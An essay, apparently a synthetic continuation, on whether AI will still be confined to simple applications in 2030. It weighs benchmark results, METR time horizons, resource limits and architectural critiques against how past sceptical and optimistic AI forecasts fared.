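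The Government Office for Science's update contains predictions, although the office denies making any. According to the update, AI's capabilities "will continue to increase", and by 2030 systems will probably act more independently and do a wider range of professional work. These forecasts include no numbers and no way to test them. Together with the removal of AI Disappoints, they suggest that British officials and their advisers now think very limited AI in 2030 is unlikely. They don't show *how* unlikely, since officials could have made the same changes whether they put the chance at 5% or 20%.

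When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed AI would be very capable and used only the three scenarios with the most advanced AI, because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern such AI. This is reasonable for a stress test, but the department could miss the problems of a world like Slow Burn, in which hospitals might pay for systems that never become reliable enough to run unsupervised.

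### What companies and investors expect

The leading AI developers have said publicly that they know how to build artificial general intelligence. They have an interest in saying so, since they need investors to pay for their data centres. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on this threshold, partly because the term has no precise, agreed definition. Without one, a company can claim success whenever it likes, even if critics will always be able to deny it.

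Estimates of AI's economic value sound more exact but can be just as hard to check. Epoch AI cites a 2023 projection by Chui and colleagues, at the consultancy McKinsey, that generative AI could be worth trillions of dollars in existing work tasks. This is an estimate of what firms could gain, not a forecast of what they will gain by 2030. If the gains don't appear, McKinsey, which sells help with adopting AI, can say that firms adopted it too slowly.

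Epoch AI made a similar estimate and acknowledged this limitation. People could do about 34% of American work tasks remotely. Epoch AI calculates that the economy would be 1–2% larger if AI doubled output in a tenth of those tasks, and 6–10% larger if it doubled output in half of them. The gains are modest because tasks depend on one another. A software company that writes twice as much code won't sell twice as much unless its sales staff can keep up. The calculation estimates how large the gains might be but not when they would arrive, so no result in 2030 could prove it wrong.

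Revenue is much easier to check because it appears in AI developers' accounts. If it keeps tripling every year, it will reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. That would be good evidence that people were using AI a great deal, but not that AI was doing difficult work.

Heavy spending on a technology also doesn't show that it has already paid off. Epoch AI gives the example of the web, where investment in information technology reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 1999 but online sales didn't reach a similar level until about 2010. Investments in AI could likewise pay off later than 2030, even if investors are right about the technology.

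## What technical reasons are given for expecting AI to stay limited?

Epoch AI assumes in its projections that the methods behind recent progress will keep working, and sceptics give technical reasons for doubting this. Most of these sceptics are arguing that AGI is far off, which doesn't imply that AI in 2030 will be confined to simple applications. AI falls short of AGI if it can't match people at even one important kind of mental work, but it is confined to simple applications only if it can do hardly any of the difficult kinds.

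### Easy puzzles that models couldn't solve

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, Yarrow (2025) predicted that AGI would be neither here nor imminent on that date. The first of Yarrow's many reasons was that AI models failed at the ARC-AGI puzzles, which most people find easy. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help much.

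In April 2025 no model reached 5% on the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored zero. Yarrow took this to mean that the models lacked the general intelligence to solve simple problems they hadn't seen before. If so, their good results elsewhere might come more from the enormous amount of text they were trained on than from reasoning, and they would fail whenever a job involved something new, as most jobs regularly do.

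A commenter objected that test designers often choose tasks at which current models fail, so low scores on a new test are weak evidence of a lasting weakness. Later scores on ARC-AGI-2 support the objection. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored over 90% on the test by July 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a yearly competition on the same test rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

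The same thing then happened with a harder test. In March 2026 Chollet (2026), the AI researcher who devised the puzzles, introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve every game, while the leading AI models scored below 1%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how the models went wrong. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified one control that turned a container and another that poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. In another, GPT-5.5 misidentified the game as *Breakout*, an arcade game with a paddle and a ball, and wasted its moves as a result.

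GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists a score of 62.7% for Astra, released in September. According to Faisal, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% by December.

These percentages measure how efficiently a model played, not the share of games it won. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level at the test's launch was (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1. A model that needed twice as many actions as a person scored 25% on that level, and one that needed ten times as many scored only 1%, even though it finished the level.

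The software that connects the model to the game also makes a large difference to its score. The standard set-up, which produced all the scores above, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's own features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and with them Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol improved too, from 7.8% to 38.3%. Some of the early failures therefore happened because models lost their train of thought after every move.

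The new scores show that language models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but they are much weaker evidence that models can handle unfamiliar situations at work. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. Developers can also train models on similar games. Faisal reports that a tiny model trained from scratch scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2, so a respectable result on such a test doesn't require broad ability.

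Yarrow said in advance that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't show that a system was AGI, and ARC Prize says the same of its newer test. But Yarrow also said that a high score would show progress towards AGI and that several more years of low scores would mean slow progress, and progress has been fast by that standard.

The puzzles were never good evidence that AI would be confined to simple applications, because a model that fails at easy tasks can still succeed at hard ones. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The same model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish.

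### Errors that build up over long tasks

If a job takes 100 steps and every one has to be right, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job correctly only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. For a 500-step job, the figure is below 1%.

In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that language models are limited because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to Lunt, a model can't change a token once it has written it, so after a mistake it has to continue from there.

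The result is very sensitive to the error rate. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. A system could reach this level while making just as many mistakes, if it corrected nine out of ten of them. Lunt accepts that models can more easily detect a bad path and try another when they write out their reasoning. The argument is therefore weaker for work like programming, where automatic tests reveal many mistakes, than for work in which mistakes go unnoticed.

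Anthropic's account of an experiment with Claude Fable 5.2 suggests how much correcting errors can achieve. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated over 1,000 agents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code, and produced a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. If this took 10,000 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, it would have worked less than once in 20,000 attempts without corrections, so the agents must have fixed many errors. But this is a company's description of one experiment, and an operating system that starts up may still have many faults.

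METR's time horizons allow a rough test of the argument. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds on half of two-hour tasks. If its chance of making a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, its success rate would halve with every two hours added to the task, so it would succeed on a quarter of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon, because 0.5 to the power of 0.32 is about 0.8.

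METR originally measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If errors accumulating at a constant rate explained all its failures, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, but METR measured about 25 minutes. GPT-5 also failed at some fairly short tasks, presumably because they were hard for it in some other way, and a longer horizon won't necessarily fix that.

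METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. This works only if the set includes enough tasks that are too long for the model. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a model passes nearly every task, its horizon might be 20 hours or 60, and a handful of very long tasks is too few to tell which.

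METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

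That figure presumably refers to METR's usual 50% success rate, which is far too low for many uses. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a constant error rate, a firm that needs 99% success could trust it only with tasks of up to about 35 minutes. The real limit could well be shorter, since GPT-5's 80% horizon was shorter than a constant error rate implies. "Only short tasks" may remain a fair description of unsupervised AI in work where mistakes have serious consequences, even if the 50% horizon reaches months.

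The models also did much worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Karpathy's view that AI improves fastest where its answers can be checked automatically.

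Some critics think even the ordinary horizons are misleading. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because someone has to be able to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. He compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could do there with 80% success grew much more slowly than the trend implied. The data cover a short period, but they come from real work and support the sceptics.

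In the comments on Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Yarrow cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who call it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's graph. Another commenter replies that other organisations have found a similar doubling time, about four months, on very different tasks. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks METR happened to pick unusual tasks, but it doesn't answer Naam, because other researchers' tasks may be just as tidy.

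### Shortages of data, computing power and money

Progress could also stop for lack of resources. In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, Carlini (2025) wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that developers might run short of training data, computing power or funding, or that each improvement might cost far more than the last. He gave the example of GPT-4.5, which he thought only slightly better than GPT-4.

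Carlini compares AI to the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four. Someone in the 1960s might reasonably have expected a Moon base, but NASA's share then fell by half within about five years, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Language models have also depended on fast-growing budgets. By Carlini's figures, the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later.

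Epoch AI examined each of these inputs and expected none to halt growth before 2030, though it was least sure about investment. The comparison with the Moon landings is also weakest on investment. As Carlini says, putting people on the Moon made no money, so the programme depended on taxpayers' willingness to keep funding it. AI companies have customers, whose payments can fund at least part of the next round of spending.

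In the discussion of Schubert's essay, Yarrow objects to extending any trend without explaining what causes it. A car that is speeding up, for example, won't eventually exceed the speed of light. This is a fair criticism of anyone who merely extends a line on METR's graph to 2030. It applies less to Epoch AI's projection of computing power, which is based on an account of where the chips, electricity and money would come from.

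The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different worry about costs in 2025. He argued that much of the recent improvement in AI came from letting models reason for longer before answering. Developers pay for a model's training once, but someone has to pay for this extra reasoning every time the model does a job. As a result, AI might be able to do difficult work in 2030 but be too expensive to use for most of it.

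ARC Prize's results for Astra partly support Ord. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or over $190 a game even if it covered all 135 games in the test. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each they completed. But longer reasoning didn't always cost more. At medium effort, Astra scored only 38.6% and cost $48,090, perhaps because it wasted more moves.

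More recently, METR examined unpublished Anthropic data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very unsure of that number.

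METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. If AI can speed up research this much, better methods might make up for some shortages. But METR said it wasn't confident in its conclusion, and its measure of progress covered tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't assess the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The 12 months also end in late 2027, and a shortage of electricity or investment could easily come after that.

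A shortage would stop AI from improving, but it wouldn't make existing models worse. If progress stalls, Carlini expects models to become cheaper and companies to build them into more products. If developers ran out of money in 2028, people in 2030 would still have the models of 2028. Shortages are therefore a reason to expect AI in 2030 to be closer to today's, but they support a forecast of "only simple applications" only to the extent that today's AI is already confined to them.

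### Language models as the wrong design

Lunt thinks that language models will reach a plateau however much money developers spend, and predicts that people will broadly acknowledge this by the end of 2027. In his view, the models have become much better at shallow thinking, which is recall and step-by-step reasoning, including very complicated arithmetic. He thinks they have hardly improved at deep thinking, which happens when the unconscious mind makes a useful new connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough.

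Lunt attributes the limits of language models to their design. To produce each token, a model passes information through a fixed series of layers (96 in GPT-3), and the information never returns to an earlier layer. This is enough to add 23 and 15, but not to do a calculation that needs hundreds of successive steps. A model can get around this limit by writing out the steps, but Lunt compares this to solving a hard problem while having to stop every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else. People can hold many half-formed ideas in mind without putting them into words, and he thinks deep thinking depends on this.

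The comparison exaggerates how much the models forget. When a typical language model produces a token, it can use internal results it calculated for earlier tokens as well as the words themselves. Carlini also lists the fixed number of steps among the supposed limits that models have already partly overcome by writing out their reasoning.

Carlini also replies, more generally, that physics explains why no hot-air balloon will ever reach the Moon, but no known law sets a similar limit for language models. He was once fairly sure that predicting the next word could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He now asks sceptics to name in advance the achievement that would change their minds. He suspects that there is a limit, but admits that he has no idea what it will be.

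Lunt did name some achievements in advance, predicting that by the end of 2027 AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. That prediction may prove wrong. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team cites a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by a mathematician working with Claude. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be hard to call it an accident, although it would be unclear how many of the ideas came from Claude. Lunt could also reply that mathematics is unusual because people can check a proof line by line. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't count against him, because he expected AI to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the same date.

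Karpathy has made the related complaint that language models don't learn on the job. A new employee who spends a year at a firm learns which customers complain and which forms nobody reads. A language model normally finishes training before the firm starts using it, so it can use such details only if someone supplies them again.

Notes can make up for some of this. According to ARC Prize, Astra developed its own shorthand for recording objects, rules and unfinished plans while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, and used these notes in later moves. But a year's experience of an office is much harder to write down than a short game with a few fixed rules, partly because people often don't know which of the things they have learned will matter.

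Even if language models are the wrong design for AGI, they may still be good enough for a lot of difficult work. In a 2024 podcast interview, Chollet called them a dead end on the way to AGI. Afifi-Sabet recounts in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet also thought they could still become more powerful, more autonomous and more useful to businesses. Lunt's argument allows for even more such work, because he estimates that about 90% of human thinking is the kind that language models do well. If he is right, AI could remain incapable of deep thinking in 2030 and still do most of the thinking in most jobs.

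## How did earlier claims about what machines could not do turn out?

People have argued since at least the 1960s that computers could not do some kinds of mental work, and enough time has passed to check many of their claims. The best-known claims are useful for seeing how sceptics go wrong, but not for estimating how often they do, because claims often become famous when machines disprove them. Some of the claimed limits held for decades.

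### Dreyfus on chess and everyday language

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the most prominent early critic of AI. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, divided intelligent activities into four groups:

- Some need only memory or habit, such as translating word by word with a dictionary.
- Some have rules simple enough for a machine to work through completely, such as noughts and crosses.
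- Some, such as chess and go, have exact rules but far too many possibilities to check.
- Some have no exact rules at all, such as solving a riddle or understanding an ordinary sentence.

Dreyfus thought digital computers could handle memory and simple rules but would make little progress in chess or go. He called everyday activities such as using language "totally intractable" for them. He set no deadline, though he wrote that the boundary of what they could do was near.

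Dreyfus's reason was that people don't search through possibilities one by one. A good chess player is dimly aware of the whole board and focuses on the part that matters. Someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually understands it from context, without listing everything it could mean. Dreyfus believed that a machine working in separate, unambiguous steps couldn't do either.

The chess programs of the time seemed to support his view. One of the most famous lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. But Dreyfus was probably already wrong when he wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess". According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program written by students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could beat amateurs by 1962. A later MIT program, MacHack VI, beat a rated player in a tournament in 1967. It also played Dreyfus, and according to *MacHack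 Attack*, it escaped from a bad position and checkmated him in the middle of the board. The MIT researcher Seymour Papert included a section called "Computers Can't Play Chess", with a subsection called "Nor Can Dreyfus", in his hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 a program from DeepMind beat one of the world's best go players. Dreyfus was wrong about chess because a machine could play well without playing the way humans do. Deep Blue had nothing like a player's dim awareness of the board, and won largely by examining an enormous number of positions very fast.

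Dreyfus's claim about language held up much longer. For about half a century, no program could hold an ordinary conversation on any subject that came up. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser admits that he was judging with hindsight and can't be sure Dreyfus's paper would have persuaded him in 1965.

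The language models that broke this limit run on digital computers, so taken literally the claim was false. But as Muehlhauser points out, Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. Dreyfus also accepted that a very different sort of machine might succeed. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, the kind of system language models are based on. Dreyfus was wrong to think such a machine would need new hardware, since an ordinary digital chip can do the network's calculations.

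### Limits that came with a date

Shannon made one of the better forecasts of the period. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, he called neural network research important in the long run, but didn't expect spectacular results within "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in understanding the brain. Networks then had at most a few thousand simulated nerve cells, while he estimated that a human brain had ten billion (the true figure is about 86 billion). Even with enough cells, nobody would have known how to connect them.

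He was right about the next twenty years. Both of his reasons later stopped applying, because computers became powerful enough for much larger networks and researchers found ways for a network to adjust its connections by learning from examples.

A decade after Shannon's forecast, the British mathematician James Lighthill predicted a limit on AI that would last until the end of the century. The body that funded British research had asked him for an outsider's view of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to people in the field. In his survey, the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he reported that most people who had studied general problem-solving programs thought it unrealistic to expect a general system in the 20th century that could learn and make good use of a large body of knowledge. He agreed, writing that such a program seemed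 "as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main reason was what he called the combinatorial explosion. As a program's knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the pieces grows far faster. In chess, if each position allows 30 moves, the next two moves can go 30² = 900 ways, the next four 30⁴ = 810,000 ways, and the next eight 30⁸, or about 656 billion ways. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead. Programs could avoid the explosion if people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, but those programs then worked only on that problem.

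Lighthill's forecast came true. Nobody had built a system like that by 2000, and language models that could answer questions on almost any subject arrived about twenty years later. He had refused to speculate beyond the end of the century because he considered anything later too uncertain.

The report's effect on British research doesn't seem to explain why its forecast came true. The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and funders for almost a decade, and the government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. But research continued in America and Japan, and nobody there built a general system by 2000 either.

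Lighthill was less accurate when he gave no date. He wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". By 1998, a neural network system that Yann LeCun had helped develop was reading several million bank cheques a day.

Most big breakthroughs don't happen in any given twenty years, so it is fairly safe to predict that one won't. So neither man's success shows that sceptics are usually right when they name a date. Their forecasts were still worth making, because other respected scientists expected the opposite, and some had written to Lighthill that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

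### Work for which nobody could write the rules

Economists later drew a similar line between what computers could and couldn't do at work. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane tried to explain why demand for graduates had risen as computers spread. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. Other tasks weren't routine because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "We can know more than we can tell." Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they can't say exactly how, so no programmer could write instructions for a machine to do the same.

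On this theory, computers would do much of the work of bookkeepers and bank tellers. Computers would make people more productive at diagnosing illness, writing legal documents, persuading customers and managing staff, but wouldn't take over those tasks. They would have little effect on the work of lorry drivers or cleaners.

The theory could account for about 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards university-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. The economists hedged their statements about machines' limits with "at present" and "yet", and mentioned in a footnote that researchers were working on neural networks. They set no deadline, so it would be unfair to count the paper as a failed forecast for the 2020s.

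Levy and Murnane made bolder claims the following year in their book *The New Division of Labor*, which MIT News summarised in *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that could reproduce a driver's left turn across oncoming traffic. Levy also thought selling to an undecided customer would remain human work, because a good salesperson constantly adjusts her argument to the customer's facial expressions and tone of voice.

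Driverless taxis now make those left turns in several cities, though they arrived much later than their developers promised. Language models draft legal documents. The cheque example was already out of date in 2003, although people still had to read the least legible handwriting. David Autor, one of the three economists, wrote in 2015 that a computer couldn't readily identify a bird's species from a fleeting glimpse, but an app that could do so came out later that year.

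The argument behind these examples has three steps:

- A computer can do a task only if a programmer can write rules for it.
- Nobody can write the rules for reading scrawled handwriting.
- Therefore a computer can't read scrawled handwriting.

It is still hard to write rules for recognizing handwritten digits, because some people put a bar through a 7, some 1s look like 7s, and every rule one might write has thousands of exceptions. But computers no longer need such rules to read digits. A developer can show a neural network many thousands of handwritten digits, each labelled with the right answer. Whenever the network gets one wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers that determine its output. This continues until the network gets nearly all of them right. It can then read digits it has never seen, although nobody wrote a rule for a 7 and nobody could easily find one among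 those numbers.

Polanyi's observation explains why people can't program many skills, but a machine may still be able to learn them from examples. People learn many of the same skills this way, without being told the rules.

This change of method had already begun when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published their well-known 2013 study of jobs and automation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, quotes them as saying that what computers can do depends on "the ability of a programmer to write a set of procedures or rules". They inferred that computers would do best at tasks with a clear, measurable standard of success. Erdil argues that progress in neural networks over the following decade proved this wrong.

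Frey and Osborne knew that machine learning was spreading to non-routine work, which is largely why they put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. But they also thought that the need for originality and persuasion would limit automation, and language models have since made a good deal of progress in both.

Frey and Osborne's point about measurable success has held up better than their point about rules. Erdil notes that a clear standard still matters, but now for the reason Karpathy gives: it lets developers reward right answers during training. Frey and Osborne's conclusion still looks sensible in programming and mathematics, though their original reason for it no longer holds.

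### Why people expect more of the same

Erdil thinks forecasters keep making the mistake of assuming that AI will next master the tasks that look, to a person, like those it already does well. When programs followed written rules, people expected them to take over more work with clear rules. From 2012 to 2019 the most successful systems learned from labelled examples to predict something, such as what was in a photograph, so economists began to describe AI as a machine for making predictions, before models appeared that could write and draw.

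In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably do it then or in the near future. This suited the methods of the time, which needed huge numbers of labelled examples. A person can label a photograph "cat" or "not cat" in under a second, so developers could collect such examples cheaply.

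Ng's rule describes only what AI could do, so an AI that writes an essay doesn't contradict it. But readers who took it as a limit were wrong within a few years. Ng also included a table of what AI could do at the time. Erdil observes that it did not include programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, which were among AI's best-known abilities by 2025.

The economist Gary Smith and the technology researcher Jeffrey Funk tried to demonstrate a limit with examples in 2021. In Mind Matters' *A World Without Work?*, they listed three questions that AI algorithms couldn't answer:

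- Would a mixture of orange juice and milk taste good with added salt?
- Who was the American president in 1700?
- What number comes before 10,000?

Their reason was that algorithms don't know what words mean. They also put an English passage through Google Translate into Spanish and back, and "knows best" came out as "tastes better". The Spanish word *sabe* can mean "knows" or "tastes", and the program used the wrong meaning. Dreyfus had thought machines couldn't handle this kind of ambiguity.

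Today's leading chatbots easily answer all three questions, replying that salt won't rescue the drink, that the United States didn't exist in 1700, and that the number is 9,999. Smith and Funk's examples were reasonable criticisms of the AI of 2021, but the two drew a much broader conclusion from them, that AI "cannot replace any job that requires critical thinking, wisdom, or common sense". Nobody can score that claim because it has no date or test. The correct answers also don't settle whether chatbots know what words mean. They may, or they may have found another way to the right answer, as Deep Blue did in chess.

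Erdil sees the same mistake in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu assumes, roughly, that language models could affect about 20% of work, measured by wages, and that it would pay to automate 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Automation would save 30% of the labour cost of those tasks. Since labour is about half of their total cost, the overall saving is 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

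Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a technology that only improves on what the language models of the time could do. He objects that AI will also learn to do work those models couldn't do at all, which would raise the 20%. He may be right, but most of Acemoglu's ten years are still to come, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

Erdil instead suggests starting from a task's inherent difficulty, using the human brain as a guide. He reasons that evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ calculations to find the brain's way of learning, while people have so far used perhaps 10³⁰ in developing AI. That leaves 15 tenfold increases, and he treats each as equally likely to be the one that produces a method as good as the brain's. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15, giving a 20% chance of finding such a method by then. He halves this to 10% in case his model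 is wrong, but thinks the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher, because more computing power could make up for a worse method.

The 20% estimate rests on guesses. If people had used only 10²⁶ calculations so far, which Erdil also considers possible, it would fall to about 16%. Nobody knows whether each tenfold increase is equally likely to be enough for human-level AI. The estimate is a good reason not to rule out human-level AI by 2030, but it is poor evidence for any exact probability.

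Forecasting from AI's present abilities works better over short periods than Erdil's examples suggest. He agrees that it often predicts the pace of improvement well on tasks AI can already do to some extent, and he warns against relying on it "beyond a horizon of a few years". 2030 is only a few years away, so someone forecasting how well AI will write software by then can reasonably start from how well it does now. The method is riskier for work that AI can barely do today, such as running a busy kitchen.

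Robots are a good test because a panel of researchers predicted their limits in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report on a typical North American city that Stanford University published in 2016. The panel expected robots to deliver packages and clean offices, but thought that technical problems and the high cost of reliable machinery would restrict commercial robots to narrowly defined uses "for the foreseeable future". It gave no date for that limit, though the report is about 2030. The limit still looks reasonable for homes. It also fits Erdil's approach, since he expects AI to match people at scientific reasoning before it matches them at seeing and moving, where evolution has made people far more efficient.

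### Limits that people have bet on

To make a bet, a sceptic has to specify what would prove them wrong and by when. A former contestant in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school pupils, bet that no AI would win a gold medal there before 2027. He lost about 20 months before the deadline. He knew from competing how hard the problems were for people, but this was little help in predicting how hard they would be for AI.

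In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave one of his university exams to ChatGPT, which got a D. He then bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would get As on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, and Caplan gave it an A on the same kind of exam. One A didn't settle the bet, but models have improved greatly since then, and Caplan has in effect lost.

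The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a much harder bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks at the end of 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks are fairly practical, such as learning almost any new video game within hours, or turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check. Another is writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. Three others are writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

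The bet is still open. If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if Marcus wins, Brundage will give $20,000. To break even, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning (20,000/22,000) and Marcus needs only about 9%, so Marcus could accept the bet without believing that AI would probably fall short.

Marcus would also win if AI did everything on the list except the book, the screenplay and the discovery. But AI that could write long, bug-free programs and learn nearly any game in an afternoon would not be confined to simple applications.

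## How did earlier promises of rapid AI progress turn out?

Dreyfus was partly answering Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. In a 1957 talk that Muehlhauser quotes, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics thought had real aesthetic value. He also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

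Nobody can check that last prediction, because it has no date, and whether the one about music came true depends on which critics you ask. The chess prediction was precise, and it failed. In 1968 the best chess programs were still well below master level, and Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline.

Many early researchers cared about chess because they thought a machine could play it well only by capturing the core of human thinking. They were wrong, since Deep Blue beat the world champion but could do almost nothing else.

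Simon is best known for predicting that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He wrote this in 1960, but people usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. The deadline was therefore 1980, or 1985 if counted from the reprint. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep some jobs, such as driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

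But Simon's reason for this was comparative advantage. Suppose a machine does accounts a hundred times as fast as a person and digs gardens twice as fast. If there aren't enough machines for everything, it makes sense for machines to do the accounts and people to dig the gardens, even though machines are better at both. Simon was therefore predicting a limit on how far people would use machines, not on what machines could do. He was badly wrong about what machines could do, but much better at guessing which work people would keep, since rough physical work is still among the hardest for machines.

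### Doctors, drivers and radiologists

In the 2010s several optimists made predictions about particular jobs. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said in 2012 that "eighty percent of what doctors do will be replaced by technology" within a decade. By 2022 no AI system could do anything close to 80% of a doctor's work, and doctors used machine learning only as an aid in narrow tasks. The prediction failed because of limited capability rather than slow adoption. There were also more doctors than before, although that alone doesn't show the prediction was wrong, because doctors freed from most of their work might see more patients.

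In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that his eldest son was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". This was a goal rather than a forecast, but it had a clear deadline of late 2019. In 2020 Waymo, the project's successor, offered driverless rides to the public only in parts of Phoenix, Arizona. Capability was again the main problem, because the cars could drive without a person but not in most places.

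Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is harder to judge. In 2016 Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, counts the prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

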